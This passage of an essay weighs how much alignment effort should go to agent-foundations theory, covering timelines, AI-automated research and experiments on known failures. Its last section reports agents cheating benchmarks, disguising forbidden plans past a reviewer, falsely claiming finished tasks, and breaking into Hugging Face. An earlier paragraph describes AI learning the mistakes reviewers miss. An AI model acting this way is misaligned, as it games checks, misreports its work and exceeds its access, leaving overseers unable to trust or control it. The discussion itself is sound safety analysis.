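Some supporters of theory use the deadline as an argument for starting now. One of them imagines that aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Hundreds of people can share 900 of those years, but the other 100 consist of four tasks that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If advanced AI is 24 years away, hiring more people won't get those tasks done in time. He thinks theory consists mostly of tasks like these, partly because new concepts sometimes can't be developed until a generation of researchers has grown up with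 the flawed old ones.

If he's right, it would be a mistake to let theory die out and plan to revive it later. But his example needs only four people for the slow tasks, so it supports a small permanent share much better than a large one.

### Telling good theory from bad

A critic of Wentworth's essay complained that agent foundations lacks reliable signs of whether researchers are making useful progress or just producing "a bunch of cool math". A defender of natural abstractions pointed to an experiment in which neural networks still represented unfamiliar data in similar ways, as one might expect from the theory. The critic replied that such results don't show an advanced AI will rely on these concepts so heavily that people could find its goals and redirect them.

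One reply is that good theorists often go years without visible results. Another commenter cited Darwin and Einstein, who each needed about ten years to get from a first inkling to a theory, and argued that the most important requirement was a willingness to stay confused. But people remember Darwin and Einstein because they were right. Plenty of others stayed confused for ten years and turned out to be wrong, and a funder can't easily tell the two groups apart in the fifth year.

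Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, recall that most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence for it. Physicists gave it up after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Agent foundations has produced few predictions that an experiment could refute, so a wrong idea could last a long time. This weakens the neglect argument, which assumes that extra researchers find the next most useful work. If nobody can recognise that work, many of them will do something else.

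### Handing the theory to AI

AI could finish research that people have too little time or too few researchers to complete. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that a theory is worth starting a few years before advanced AI arrives, even if people would need decades to complete it, because they could tell the AI to work on it. Without even a very incomplete theory, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

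Commenters raised three objections:

- Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to choose to spend AI labour on the theory. If the heads of AI companies don't respect it, their AI systems probably won't work on it, so theorists should put much more effort into being credible.
- Lucas Teixeira expected companies to reserve their computing power for their own research once AI could do research well.
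- Charbel-Raphaël thought that short timelines still cut the usefulness of long-term theory by a factor of about ten. Every hour spent on it is an hour not spent on existing systems or on policy, and a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas in the AI that inherits it.

In the toy model, Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten lowers a 10 per cent chance to 1 per cent, and a share of 12.5 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

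Wentworth's answer to Jurkovic and Teixeira was that no company keeps its lead for long, so as long as one company sells access to a nearly leading model, theorists can use it without anybody's approval. That was a fair description of April 2025. By June 2026, Sequent was warning that some of the most capable models would not be widely available for long periods, and that outsiders might need expensive security to get access. A theorist working alone probably could not afford that security.

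By 2026 there was also evidence about what AI can do for research. Sequent cites the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which frontier AI models disproved. The conjecture says that the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that are exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The result suggests that AI could soon do much of the proving in agent foundations, such as improving the bounds in infra-Bayesianism.

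The Erdős result doesn't show that AI can do the part theorists find hardest, because Erdős had already stated his problem precisely. Sequent notes that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that current models have much less of the judgement this requires than the best researchers do. In logical induction, for instance, the crucial step was to define a good reasoner as one that no efficient trader can exploit. Nobody has found a comparable definition for the agent that chooses between $5 and $10, so there is no theorem yet for an AI to prove.

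Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can check the answer, from "fuzzy" ones, such as deciding what a paper implies. On some fuzzy tasks, they write, human judgement is systematically wrong, and an AI trained to win human approval will learn to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Researchers can normally correct such mistakes later, but an AI company that wrongly concludes its next system is safe may not be able to.

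Whether a theorem about ideal agents applies to a real AI system is a matter of judgment, and Open Philanthropy struggled with it even when people had written the papers. A large volume of polished AI-written theory would be even harder to judge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He suggests first automating the research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, then using it to help automate the rest safely. Sequent makes a related case for theory, arguing that a project that combines proofs and experiments has two ways to catch false progress. It concedes, however, that its theorems will describe simplified cases.

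Extra labour may also help only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing and coordinating their work. A million AI assistants would quickly finish the 900 shareable person-years in the earlier example, but they would help with the four slow tasks only if each assistant thought much faster than a person or could split tasks that people couldn't.

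### Automated research on known failures

AI has made more progress on the experimental side of alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten well-known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem at the same time and shared their results as they went. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score from a separate program, and then tried again, for up to 48 hours in total.

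For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The researchers then asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the problems, and allowed them up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

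The comparison favours the agents because people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. But the difference in cost is so large that it would matter even if the agents were considerably worse than they look.

In the toy model, experimenters shouldn't move to theory just because AI makes them more productive. If AI makes every machine-learning researcher ten times as productive, V rises by p₂ log 10 whatever the split, so the best split doesn't change. Moving would make sense only if the agents came close to solving the known problems, leaving people little to do on them. Even then, the people the agents replace could work on other experimental problems. Chen and colleagues mention failures that nobody has a test for yet, and failures that appear only when an AI works on its own for days. They also warn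 that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and agent foundations is research of that kind.

### Models that break the rules, and a pause

Chen and colleagues confirmed that the same agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent submitted the same model again to try for a higher score by chance. In others, an agent copied the format of a test into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Other models misbehave more often when a task can't be done honestly. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. OpenAI's agents went further in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face.

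These incidents are evidence that current training doesn't reliably produce systems that stay within their instructions. They should lower confidence in existing methods, and that alone increases the share of researchers who should work on theory. If machine-learning research has a 35 per cent chance of success instead of 70, a theory with a 1 per cent chance should get 2.8 per cent of the staff instead of 1.4. But the incidents don't make theory more likely to work. Developers and outside researchers found the failures by watching what the systems did, and exploiting a flawed measure of success is one of the ten problems that Chen and colleagues' agents reduced by experiment. The cheating is also a reason for caution about leaving theory to AI. Agents that look for loopholes in a benchmark may also look for them in a reviewer's judgement, which is often the only check on theoretical work.

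A long pause in AI development would help theory more than any of this. Researchers would have time to finish slow work, and people would need a good idea of how to use the extra years. Theorists who expect a pause can reasonably want more colleagues now. But MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, thinks it will very probably fail to get one, so the expected benefit is much smaller. A pause lasting decades would also give the field time to train new theorists, but they would need experienced teachers, and most of the members of MIRI's old team who could teach them now work for one organisation.
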